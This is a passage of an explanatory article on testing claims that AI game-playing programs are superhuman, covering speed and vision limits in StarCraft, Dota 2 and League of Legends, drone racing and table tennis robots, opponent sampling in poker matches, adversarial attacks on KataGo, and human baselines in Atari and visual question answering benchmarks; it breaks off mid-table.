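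5. **Limit reaction time and accuracy as well.** The tester should match the spread of human response times as well as the average, and measure how often people miss.

The right APM limit depends on what the tester wants to show. By Korzekwa's figures, a limit of about 350 over five seconds of combat would keep a program within the range that professionals commonly reach. A limit of 215 would be stricter, and at least one professional won a tournament game without exceeding it. If a program still beats the best players at 215, it is hard to object that it won by clicking faster. A program that wins only at 350 might still have an advantage in speed, because it could reach 350 in every fight and a person reaches it only occasionally.

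The tester should then repeat the match at several caps, for example 150, 215, 350 and 500 APM, in random order so that the human's learning or fatigue isn't mistaken for an effect of speed. The opponents and all other conditions should stay the same. If the program's win rate stays about the same from 500 down to 215, its wins don't depend on speed in that range. If the win rate falls sharply, the superhuman claim applies only above a certain speed, which the tester should report with the claim.

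The tester also has to decide whether to retrain the program for each cap. Slowing down a finished program shows how much its current style depends on speed, but may underestimate how well it could play after practicing at the lower speed. Retraining corrects for this, but it takes much more computation, and the results then also depend on how well each training run went.

Detecting a fall in an AI's win rate from 75% to 60% with 80% power requires about 150 games at each speed cap, or 600 for four caps, which is more than most professionals would agree to play. A practical compromise is to find the range where speed matters through games between programs, and to save the human games for the strictest cap that the tester considers fair.

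## Limits on sight, and what equal terms are for

Developers decide what a program knows about a game as well as how fast it can act. A person playing StarCraft II sees one part of the map at a time and has to recognize what is on the screen and remember what was happening elsewhere. In December 2018, AlphaStar did not have to do most of this work because the game sent it a list of every visible unit with its exact position and health.

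### Four ways to see a game

| What the program receives | Example | Work this saves the program |
|---|---|---|
| Exact data on the whole map | OpenAI Five; AlphaStar in December 2018 | looking around, recognizing units, and remembering what is going on in places it can already see |
| Exact data within one screen | AlphaStar's camera version | recognizing units |
| The pixels of the screen | DeepMind's Quake III agents | reading a physical display through a lens |
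| A camera pointed at a monitor | proposed for xAI's Grok 5 | moving the eyes, if the camera takes in the whole screen sharply |

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, had a raw interface, receiving game data instead of a picture. At every step it got about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see, information that a human player has to gather by moving the view and clicking. Berner and colleagues tried to give the program only information that a human could also find, and they left out a few small things that people can see. They didn't use the picture because they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed.

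Even a raw interface doesn't show a program everything. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, a "fog of war" hides any area that a player's units can't see, so the program still has to scout and remember what it finds.

AlphaStar's camera version got the same kind of data, but only for about one screen's worth of the map at a time, and it had to use actions to look elsewhere. The version that played on the European ladder in 2019 still had some advantages over a human. It could select its own units anywhere on the map, and it could aim at points outside its view more accurately than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to its early training on human games.

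Programs that work from pixels also have to learn what the picture shows, as DeepMind's Quake III agents and many Atari programs did. Such programs can get less information than a person does. The Quake III agents saw only 84 by 84 pixels, about 7,000 in all, while an ordinary monitor has about two million. This may be why people hit distant targets more often than the agents did. A program that watches a monitor through a camera also has to deal with glare, blur and the camera's delay.

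### AlphaStar's camera version against MaNa

Many people thought AlphaStar's view of the whole map had helped it beat MaNa 5–0. Korzekwa asked 20 people, mostly friends and colleagues, to rate 12 possible reasons for the result, and they rated the program's peak speed and its camera control highest. He agreed that seeing the whole map was probably a significant advantage. AlphaStar did not have to use actions to look around, and in the five December games it very effectively controlled units in distant parts of the map at the same time.

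DeepMind replied that AlphaStar had its own focus of attention. It switched between areas about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as MaNa and TLO did. But this figure counts changes in where the program acted, and it could see everything between those actions. If each switch had taken one action, looking around would have used about 11% of its average of 277 actions per minute. In a fight on two fronts, the share would have been higher.

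DeepMind then ran a better test, in which it trained one new agent with the raw interface and another that had to move a camera, both for seven days against the existing AlphaStar agents. Both reached more than 7,000 MMR on the internal rating, and the camera agent was almost as strong as the raw-interface agent. DeepMind took this as support for its view that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not because of the raw interface.

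On January 24, 2019, MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in a live broadcast. He repeatedly flew a small force into AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar kept turning its whole army around to deal with it. There are three main explanations for AlphaStar's loss, though it may also have been chance.

One explanation is that the prototype had not trained enough. It had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa points out that the agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the prototype and lost 94% of their training games against MaNa's opponents. In Blizzard's model, that is a gap of almost 900 MMR.

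But the training times are not directly comparable, because the December agents began by playing weak opponents, while the prototype trained against a collection that already contained strong ones. On DeepMind's chart, the new agents reached a higher rating in seven days than the agents that beat MaNa reached in 14. If that rating is a good guide to strength against people, lack of training does not explain the loss.

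Another possibility is that the camera made the prototype weaker. Korzekwa noticed that the prototype was worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army. It also had to remember what was happening out of view. Vinyals and colleagues later tested the camera view separately and found that it made their agents weaker. DeepMind's two ratings suggest that the effect was small, but those came from games against other programs, which may seldom have attacked in two places at once.

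The last explanation is that AlphaStar had an obvious weakness all along and MaNa found it. He had already lost five games to the program and had five weeks to think about them. An internal rating can't reveal such a weakness unless some agent in the collection happens to use a tactic that exploits it. In replays from the ladder that summer, AlphaStar also made strange mistakes, such as trapping itself in its base with its own buildings, crowding its units into dangerous bottlenecks, and sticking to a failing plan.

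Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the short training mattered most, but found the third explanation hard to dismiss. The ladder replays make it more likely, since they show similar mistakes after months of further work. The explanations are also compatible, because a program that can't see its base and its army at once is easier to fool with a raid.

One game can't show whether the camera caused AlphaStar's loss. Even if the camera made no difference, a single loss in AlphaStar's six games against MaNa would have come in the camera game one time in six. Having MaNa try the same raids on the December agents would test whether the weakness was there before the camera. To measure the camera's effect, DeepMind would need about 60 games with each interface to tell a win rate of 90% from one of 70% with 80% power.

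DeepMind's conclusion therefore goes further than its evidence. The two ratings show that an agent with a camera could do nearly as well against other programs as an agent without one, but the camera agent lost the only game it played against a professional.

### Grok 5 and a real camera

In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match in which the program would see the game through a real camera. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports his announcement that Grok 5, the next model from his company xAI, would play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends is similar to Dota 2 and is played by two teams of five. Grok 5 was to learn the game by reading and experimenting.

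GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes Musk's two conditions for the match. Grok could watch the monitor only through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and its "reaction latency and click rate" had to be "no faster than human".

T1, the South Korean team that had just won the world championship, accepted. According to Sheep Esports (2025), Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's developer, Riot Games, answered Musk with "Let's Discuss :)". At a press conference that December, T1's star, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said he believed his team could win.

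The match has almost certainly not taken place. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* found in April 2026 that nobody had confirmed a date. Financial News had reported that xAI aimed to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), Musk was still predicting that Grok 5 could overtake a rival model within months. On December 7, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) described Grok 5 as still unreleased.

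The conditions are among the strictest that anyone has proposed for a match of this kind, but they leave a lot open. Nobody has said which human sets the limit on speed. Sheep Esports took the limit to be average human ability, while IBTimes Australia took it to be a professional's. Under the second reading, Grok could be much faster than most people. Musk also set no limit on how accurately Grok may click, and did not say whether it would hear the game's sound, which players use to notice things off screen.

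Limiting an AI to human eyesight restricts it less than it might seem. A person with 20/20 vision can make out details about one sixtieth of a degree across. On a 24-inch monitor with 1920 by 1080 pixels, seen from 60 centimeters, each pixel covers about 1.6 times that, so a person can see every pixel, and so can a camera with the same sharpness.

But a person has this sharpness only at the center of their gaze, in a spot about two degrees wide. On that monitor, the spot is about 2 centimeters across, or 0.2% of the screen. People notice movement elsewhere, but they have to move their eyes to read a health bar or the small map in the corner, and they can do that only about three times a second. A camera that sees the whole screen at 20/20 sharpness has no such limit. To match a person, xAI would have to blur everything outside a small area and make Grok choose where to point it. This would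 be the same kind of restriction as the AlphaStar camera, on a much smaller scale.

Team games also raise the question of what information teammates share. Five human players each see their own screen and have to talk to one another. In OpenAI Five, a copy of the same network controlled each hero, and the copies saw almost the same data. Musk's two conditions don't rule out a single Grok that watches all five screens and so would not need to communicate.

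### Drones and table tennis robots

In a match between physical machines, the organizers can't give the program exact data on the whole world, because no such feed exists. Each machine has to measure its surroundings with sensors, and its body has its own strengths and weaknesses.

Drone racing comes closest to giving humans and AI equal bodies. Pilots steer their drones through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In 2022, a team at the University of Zurich raced its autonomous drone, Swift, against three human champions, who had a week to practice on the track. Both sides flew drones with the same weight, shape and motors, and Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer.

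Swift and the human pilots had different sensors and reaction times. Swift's camera delivered 30 pictures a second, and the pilots' cameras delivered 120. But Swift also had a sensor that measured the drone's acceleration and rotation, which the pilots could not feel from the ground. Swift needed about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone travels about five meters in those extra 180 milliseconds. Swift also left the starting block about 120 milliseconds earlier on average.

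Swift won 15 of the 25 races, beating the three pilots 5–4, 4–3 and 6–3. The exact 95% interval for its win rate is 39% to 79%, and a competitor equal to the pilots would win at least 15 races 21% of the time. Swift also flew the fastest race, about half a second ahead of the best human time. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision with a gate or the other drone, so its reliability was more in doubt than its speed. The races are good evidence that Swift could compete with champions, but they do not show on their own that it was better.

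A drone from Delft University of Technology raced in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 with a single forward-facing camera, which gave it a more human-like view. It beat three former Drone Racing League world champions, but in a knockout contest, which gives only a few races against each opponent.

Table tennis robots differ greatly from their human opponents. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested one against 29 people of varying skill. It beat all the beginners, a little over half the intermediate players and none of the advanced ones. The robot couldn't serve, so the researchers had to change the rules. Sony AI's robot Ace, which has since beaten ranked professionals, watches the ball with high-speed sensors around the table, while its opponents see it only from their own end.

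The differences can hurt the human in less obvious ways. Table tennis players learn to predict the next shot from an opponent's shoulders and feet, and a robot arm offers few of these hints. After his five losses to AlphaStar, MaNa told DeepMind he had realized how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. A program limited to human speed and sight still doesn't err like a human, so a professional's experience helps less against it than against another person.

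### What the limits are for

Canaan and colleagues doubt that any contest between a person and a program can be completely fair, and they warn that developers and journalists are prone to exaggerate the results. People who argue over whether a match is fair often want different things from it, and whether a limit makes sense depends on what the tester wants from it.

Many critics of AlphaStar wanted to compare its decisions with those of human players. Korzekwa argues that everyone already knows computers can act faster and track more things than people, so a win that comes from speed or sight shows little that is new. A program that makes better choices with the same information and the same number of actions has learned something new. Limits on information and actions can remove the known advantages.

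Decisions in a real-time game depend partly on how fast a player can act and how much the player can see. A StarCraft player who decides to attack in two places is also deciding how to divide limited attention. Good players choose plans they can carry out with their own hands, and a program with different limits has different good plans. Equal terms can make the result depend more on decisions, but no setting completely separates decisions from speed and sight.

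Others see speed and sight as part of ability, since nobody asks a fast professional to slow down for a slower one. Someone who needs to know what a drone or a trading program can do is interested in the whole system, including its sensors and reactions, because nobody will limit those in use. On this view, Swift's 40-millisecond reaction time is part of what makes it a good racer.

This argument is persuasive when the system will work with the same inputs that it had in the match. It is much weaker for a raw interface, which exists only because a game's developer built it. AlphaStar could not have used its list of units outside StarCraft II. A match without limits can also reward speed over other skills. Earlier StarCraft programs were far faster than any person and still lost to skilled players, so a slightly better program with the same speed might win without much progress in anything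 else.

A third group wants limits that produce good games. Professionals and spectators enjoy contests of strategy more than perfect clicking, and people can learn from a program that plays under conditions like their own. After losing five games to AlphaStar, TLO said it had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of. The limits may also help the program, as they seem to have done in DeepMind's test of different action caps.

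Interesting play is a matter of taste, though, so two groups of players could choose different limits for the same game. A developer who helps choose the limits also knows how its program performs under each, and may unintentionally choose ones that favor the program. The developer could reduce this risk by agreeing on the limits with players before any test games and publishing the program's results under stricter limits.

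| Purpose of the limits | Terms of the match | What a convincing win shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing decisions | The program sees and acts no better than its opponent | It chooses better than the best players when both have the same information and speed |
| Measuring the whole system | Each side uses everything it has | It beats the best players when it has these inputs and this speed |
| Producing good games | Players and developer agree on limits in advance | It beats the best players under the agreed rules |

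AlphaStar's 5–0 win in December 2018 supports a claim about the whole system, limited to games against MaNa on one map with a raw interface. DeepMind worded its conclusion as a claim about decisions, but supporting that would have required a series of wins by the camera version with a tighter cap on its actions. OpenAI Five's two wins over the world champions also support a claim about the whole system, since the program had both exact data and fast reactions. A win by Grok 5 under Musk's conditions would come closer to supporting a claim about decisions, provided that xAI also limited the model's gaze and aim and the two sides played enough games.

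## Choosing the human opponents and letting them adapt

Even with fair limits on a program's speed and on what it can see, a match tests it only against the people who took part, and others might prepare for it in ways that no participant tried. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many people played, how the organizers recruited them, and how long they had to learn to play against the program.

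### Why 33,000 hands can count as 1,400

Eleven professionals each played 3,000 hands against the poker program DeepStack, and some did much better than others. After AIVAT had removed most of the luck, DeepStack's edge ranged from 70 mbb/hand against the most successful player to 1,009 against the least successful. One professional's hands are therefore good evidence of how that player does against DeepStack but much weaker evidence of how others would do, so the 33,000 hands are not independent tests of how professionals do against it.

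Statisticians measure how much results from the same person resemble each other with the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people:

ICC = variance between players / (variance between players + variance between one player's hands)

If each player plays m hands, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent hands by a factor called the design effect:

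design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The same formula describes a single match in which all the games share the human's form that month. Here, the hands share a player.

Moravčík and colleagues published results for each player, which allow a rough estimate of the ICC. The 11 margins have a standard deviation of 342 mbb/hand. Luck explains little of this, because the typical standard error of one player's margin is only about 70. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the players' true margins is about √(342² − 70²) ≈ 335. A standard error of 70 after 3,000 hands implies a standard deviation of about 3,800 mbb (3.8 big blinds) for a single hand. These two standard deviations give an ICC of about 0.0075.

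An ICC below 1% matters here because the formula multiplies it by 2,999, giving a design effect of about 23.5. The 33,000 hands therefore contain as much information about professionals in general as about 1,400 hands each played by a different professional. If the hands were independent, the 95% interval for the average edge against the 11 players would be 394 ± 41 mbb/hand. Allowing for the differences between players, it is about 394 ± 230. DeepStack is clearly ahead in both intervals, but the narrow one applies only to these 11 players, and the wide one applies to other professionals like them.

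More hands from the same people would hardly help, as the next table shows for the same ICC.

| Players | Hands each | Equivalent independent hands | 95% margin of error (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3,000 | 1,400 | ±230 |
| 11 | 30,000 | 1,460 | ±225 |
| 33 | 1,000 | 3,900 | ±125 |
| 330 | 100 | 18,900 | ±55 |

Having the same players play ten times as many hands would improve the precision by about 2%. Spreading the original 33,000 hands over 33 players would nearly halve the margin of error.

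Eleven players are too few to estimate the ICC precisely. Without the two who lost most heavily, the design effect would be about 7. The design effect also depends on how much luck remains in the scores. In plain chips, a single hand varies so much that the ICC is only about 0.0003 and the design effect about 1.8. A tester who uses AIVAT therefore has more reason to recruit additional players, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between players.

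### Specialists, volunteers and dropouts

The organizers of the three best-known poker matches chose and paid their opponents in very different ways.

| | DeepStack | Libratus | Pluribus, one copy against five humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 33 self-described professionals | 4 specialists in the two-player game | 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million |
| Hands per player | 7 to 3,000 | 30,000 | 488 to 9,121 |
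| Pay | C$5,000, C$2,500 and C$1,250 for the top three finishers | $20,000 each, plus a share of $120,000 | $0.40 to $1.60 per hand |
| Average pay per hand | about C$0.20 | about $1.67 | about $1 |
| Schedule | own time, within four weeks | 20 days in a row | usually about four hours on the days they volunteered |

DeepStack's organizers accepted people who called themselves professionals when they registered. Two of the 11 finishers lost about 1,000 mbb/hand, significantly more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the rival program Libratus, describe DeepStack's opponents as professionals who did not specialize in the two-player game. They had an interest in promoting their own program, but the size of those two players' losses supports their description.

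Two-thirds of DeepStack's opponents, 22 players, stopped before they had played 3,000 hands. Their average loss, weighted by hands, was about 740 mbb/hand, nearly twice that of the finishers. Only the top three finishers won money, so players who were far behind had little reason to continue. The average over everyone therefore includes many hands by weaker or less committed players, while the average over finishers leaves out people who may have quit because they were losing. A superhuman claim concerns the best players, so the finishers are the better guide, and the top few are better still. Testers can reduce the number of people who quit by paying them to complete the match, and they should report both averages.

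Libratus played four specialists in this form of poker, which is a very small sample. If Libratus were equally likely to be better or worse than a randomly chosen specialist, it would still be better than all four one time in 16. The 99.98% significance that Brown and Sandholm report assumes that every hand is independent, so it applies only to these four people. A wider claim depends on the players being near the top, and on the assumption that a program that beats the best players would also beat everyone below them. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary opponents, but it can fail for one who has found a flaw in the program.

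The professionals had a strong financial reason to play well against Libratus, but a weaker one to cooperate. Each player's share of the $120,000 depended on how much better he did than the worst of the four. A player who found a weakness and told the others could lose part of his advantage over them. The schedule was also demanding, at about 1,500 hands a day per player for 20 days. Tired players do worse, and the results of a 20-day match can't be used to separate the effect of fatigue from that of improvements in the program.

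Libratus improved during the match. Each night, its developers' software checked which opening bet sizes the humans had used most and how far those were from the sizes already in the program's strategy. By morning, it had computed better responses to some of them and added these to the strategy. The match therefore tested the program together with its repair system, which is fair if that system will also run in later use. But it doesn't show how Libratus would have done if the humans could have kept exploiting the weaknesses they found. DeepStack's strategy stayed fixed, but its opponents had a tenth as many hands in which to study it.

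Pluribus's opponents were the strongest of the three groups by earnings, and the rules were designed to keep them playing normally. Brown and Sandholm gave each player an alias, so the humans knew which player was Pluribus but not who the others were. Players had a break at least every two hours. They were paid $1 plus half a cent for each mbb/hand of luck-adjusted winnings, within limits, and did not learn their adjusted scores until the experiment was over, so even players who were behind had a reason to make good decisions on every hand.

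The organizers chose each day's five players from those who volunteered, so who played most depended on availability. Five of the 13 professionals account for 70% of the hands that humans played, which means the result is mainly about those five. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that the hands may not be strictly independent, since people may adjust their strategy during the experiment.

These choices support different conclusions. The DeepStack match is the best evidence of how a program does against a broad range of professionals, and the Libratus match is the best evidence of how it does against a few top professionals who have time to study its play. The Pluribus match shows how a program does among strong players in a normal game, where most of the money passes between humans.

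### OpenAI Five and the public Arena

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then tested the program against anyone who wanted to play. The game used 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once.

OG had won the title the previous August and may not have been the best team by April. In a blog post the day after the match, Irpan (2019) noted that a ranking based on tournament results put OG about 11th in the world. He thought this hardly mattered, because more training would let the program catch up with any team. But the match is evidence only about the version that played.

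OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known its earlier one-on-one bot would be exploitable. It did not know whether OpenAI Five also had weaknesses that a clever opponent could use, and therefore let the public play it from April 18 to 21 in an event called Arena. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games and that the program won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it.

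The program's wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes right after the teams had picked their heroes. Without those games, it won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. With them, the rate is 99.4%. The humans would probably have lost most of the abandoned games anyway, so the true rate is likely between the two.

The losses were spread very unevenly across teams. One team won ten of the 42 games that the AI lost, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). If every team had a 1% chance of winning each game, a streak of ten would be practically impossible, so this team had found a way to win. According to press reports, several other teams won two or three games in a row, but the counts in those reports are slightly too high to fit the totals that Berner and colleagues give.

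ONE Esports describes how the team did it. In Dota 2, computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march toward each base along three lanes, and buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. The team avoided big fights, which OpenAI Five was very good at, and attacked buildings in the lanes instead. It protected its own buildings by killing enemy creeps before they reached its base. Its players also turned invisible to escape, which OpenAI Five handled poorly, and bought items that destroy buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its main building, whose destruction ends the game.

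GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, as saying that players had cataloged every weakness but found none of the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect ordinary game bots. The results partly support his claim. Thousands of people tried to beat the bot, the first human win came after 459 games, and the teams that won at least once still lost about three-quarters of their games.

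The average team played OpenAI Five only 2.3 times, which left little time to learn. Players were sharing ideas on Reddit and Discord, and a single percentage for all four days would hide any rise in the loss rate as good methods spread. OpenAI had already said it was retiring the program as a competitor, so nobody found out how many other teams could have copied the winning strategy. The 99.4% win rate is a good estimate of how OpenAI Five did against players who were mostly meeting it for the first or second time, but one team's ten-win streak is better evidence of what a prepared team could do.

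### What a record without losses rules out

A program that has never lost might still have a small chance of losing each game. If that chance is q, the probability of no losses in n games is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n games without a loss, the tester can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 3/n. The earlier figure of 3.7/n comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% at each end.

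The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. By the rule of three, its loss rate was below about 15%. People have since beaten ELF OpenGo with a method, described below, that none of those four used. The 15% bound applied only to players like those four, playing as they did then.

Sampling more people of the same kind often misses a rare opponent. If one player in 1,000 knows how to beat the program, a tester who invites 100 players at random has a 90% chance of meeting none of them. Repeated games by the same people add little here, so the tester should apply the rule to the number of players. Even if all 11 DeepStack finishers count as beaten, up to 24% of similar professionals could still have an edge over it. (The shortcut 3/n gives 27%, because it is less accurate for small n.)

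A program's record against ordinary opponents also doesn't always show how much it would lose to the opponent best able to beat it, a quantity called its exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against one who almost always chooses rock, although the second is far easier to beat. In poker, Slumbot and Act1, two strong programs from a 2016 competition, played each other too evenly to show which was better. Moravčík and colleagues tested both with an opponent that knows a program's strategy and looks for the most profitable reply at each decision. It won up to 4,020 mbb/hand from Slumbot and up to 3,302 from Act1. The same opponent lost at least 350 mbb/hand to DeepStack, which suggests that DeepStack's flaws are harder to find but doesn't prove that it has none.

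### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is the best example of a program that beats almost everyone but loses to a simple trick. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings.

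The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, a setting in which KataGo chose moves from its network's output without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when passing was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

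They repeated the training against this version and found a more serious weakness. In Go, players capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo's search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines for each move. With KataGo using 4,096 visits, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original version. With KataGo using ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

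The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No set of ladder ratings could represent this cycle.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Others have since used the method against several leading Go programs, including ELF OpenGo. Human players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

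### Repairing KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against one new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

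In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which by then had more training positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker learned to beat the latest KataGo. The third was a new program that used a different type of neural network, the vision transformer, in case the old type was the cause of the weakness.

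| Version of KataGo | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | new non-ring attack | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last attacker in the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

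The program with the new network type, which played at a professional level, also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the problem, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet positions it misjudges. They did not test this explanation.

The defenses helped. Each new version was much safer against the attacks it had already seen, and KataGo was harder to attack when it searched further. But each time, a new attacker found another way to win, using far less computation than KataGo's training. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% as much. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a person could handle without much difficulty. Tseng and colleagues found that a human expert could carry out the attacks on the repaired versions.

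If a tester finds a flaw, the developer fixes it, and the same tester can't win again, that shows only that the program is safe against the tester's current method. To show more, the developer needs new attackers who can look for new methods, ideally people who did not help find the old ones.

### Can an exploitable program be superhuman?

Those who would still call KataGo superhuman can point out that nobody plays Go perfectly, so every Go player has a strategy that would beat them. If being exploitable disqualified a player, no program for a complicated game could be called superhuman, and no human champion could be called the best player. KataGo would beat every professional who played ordinary Go. Finding its weakness took a large amount of computation, and the adversary that found it can't beat an amateur. On this view, KataGo is far stronger than any human but has a strange weakness.

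The opposing view is that calling an AI superhuman means it would do better than the best humans at the task. Once people knew about the ring attack, a strong amateur used it to win more than nine games in ten against KataGo. Professionals could presumably learn it too, and would then do better than KataGo. Humans also have weaknesses, but a professional who lost to the ring attack would study the game and avoid repeating the mistake, while a program with a fixed strategy would keep losing the same way. This difference matters most when opponents have something to gain, because they will look for a flaw and use it until someone fixes it.

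Both arguments are sound, but they concern different conditions. In 2022, KataGo was superhuman against opponents who had not studied it for weaknesses, but not against those who had. The first result matters to someone who wants a strong practice partner, and the second to someone who has to rely on a program against a determined opponent. A claim that a program is superhuman should therefore state how much access the opponents had, including how many games they could play, whether they could study the program's past games, and whether they could run a copy of it.

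Brown and Sandholm note that humans learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs as they gained experience, as MaNa did when he beat AlphaStar after five losses. They suggest that this may be because those programs' training methods are not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Developers of two-player poker programs aim for such a strategy, so they have reason to expect their programs to do well against prepared opponents. Testers still need to check, because the programs only approximate an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee in the six-player game that Pluribus plays.

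The test can have two stages. In the first, strong players who have not seen the program play a series of fixed length, to measure how it does against ordinary opponents. In the second, the tester freezes the program and lets a larger group explore it for several weeks, with access to its past games and a prize for anyone who finds a reliable way to win. Players should earn as much for sharing discoveries as for keeping them secret, unlike in the Libratus match. Those who do best should then play a new series, and only that series should count from this stage, because some of them will have done well in the exploration by luck.

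## Human baselines in AI capability evaluations

Most tests of current AI systems have no opponent. The system works through a set of questions or tasks, and the tester compares its score with a human baseline. Atari video games were an early example, because a program usually plays them alone, for points. A weak baseline makes an AI look better than it is, just as a weak opponent does.

### Atari and the two-hour human

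In 2015, DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the picture on the screen, and described its play as "human-level". The human baseline was one professional games tester, who practiced each game for about two hours before the scored rounds.

Researchers usually express results against this tester as a human-normalized score:

(program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

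The random score is what a program gets by pressing buttons at random, so 0% means random play and 100% means the tester's level. In the game Alien, random play scores about 228 points and the tester about 7,000, so a score of 3,600 is about 50%. This puts games with very different point systems on one scale. *GDI* (2021) describes it as one of the most widely used benchmarks in deep reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error.

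The human tester had only two hours of practice. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records for 58 games on a scale where the tester's score is 100%, and found a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200%, which is superhuman compared with the tester but far below the human records.

DeepMind's Agent57 later beat the human tester on all 57 games of the standard set, and its developers called this superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disagreed and argued for using world records as the baseline. In a comparison in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Agent57 beat the world record in three of the first ten games in alphabetical order. In Asteroids, it averaged about 151,000 points against a record of 10.5 million.

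World records are a harsh standard in other ways, though. A record is the best single game anyone has registered, while a program's score is an average over many games. Some records come from sessions that lasted hours, while testers usually stop a program after a fixed amount of play. In Asterix, the program in *Learnable Behavior Control* scored 999,999 against a record of 1,000,000, which counts as falling short. A fairer test of whether a program is better than the best players would compare its average with those of several record holders playing a fixed number of games under the same time limit.

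### What researchers report about their baselines

Researchers now test AI on far more than games, but many of their human baselines are no better than those used for games. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They used research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline, and applied it to each study. They concluded that existing baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

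Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, audited 101 reports that introduced visual question answering tests, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those did not give the number of participants. One report stated a time limit for participants, and one gave their screen resolution. The researchers may have run their studies carefully, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers cannot check.

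Kang and colleagues then measured how much the missing details matter. They had 120 people answer 960 two-choice questions from ten benchmarks, so guessing would score 50%. Every participant worked under four conditions. The results below are for the 100 who took part online.

| Condition | Time with the picture | When people saw the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 0.08 seconds | after the picture | 66.9% |
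| Cued glimpse | 0.08 seconds | before and after | 68.7% |
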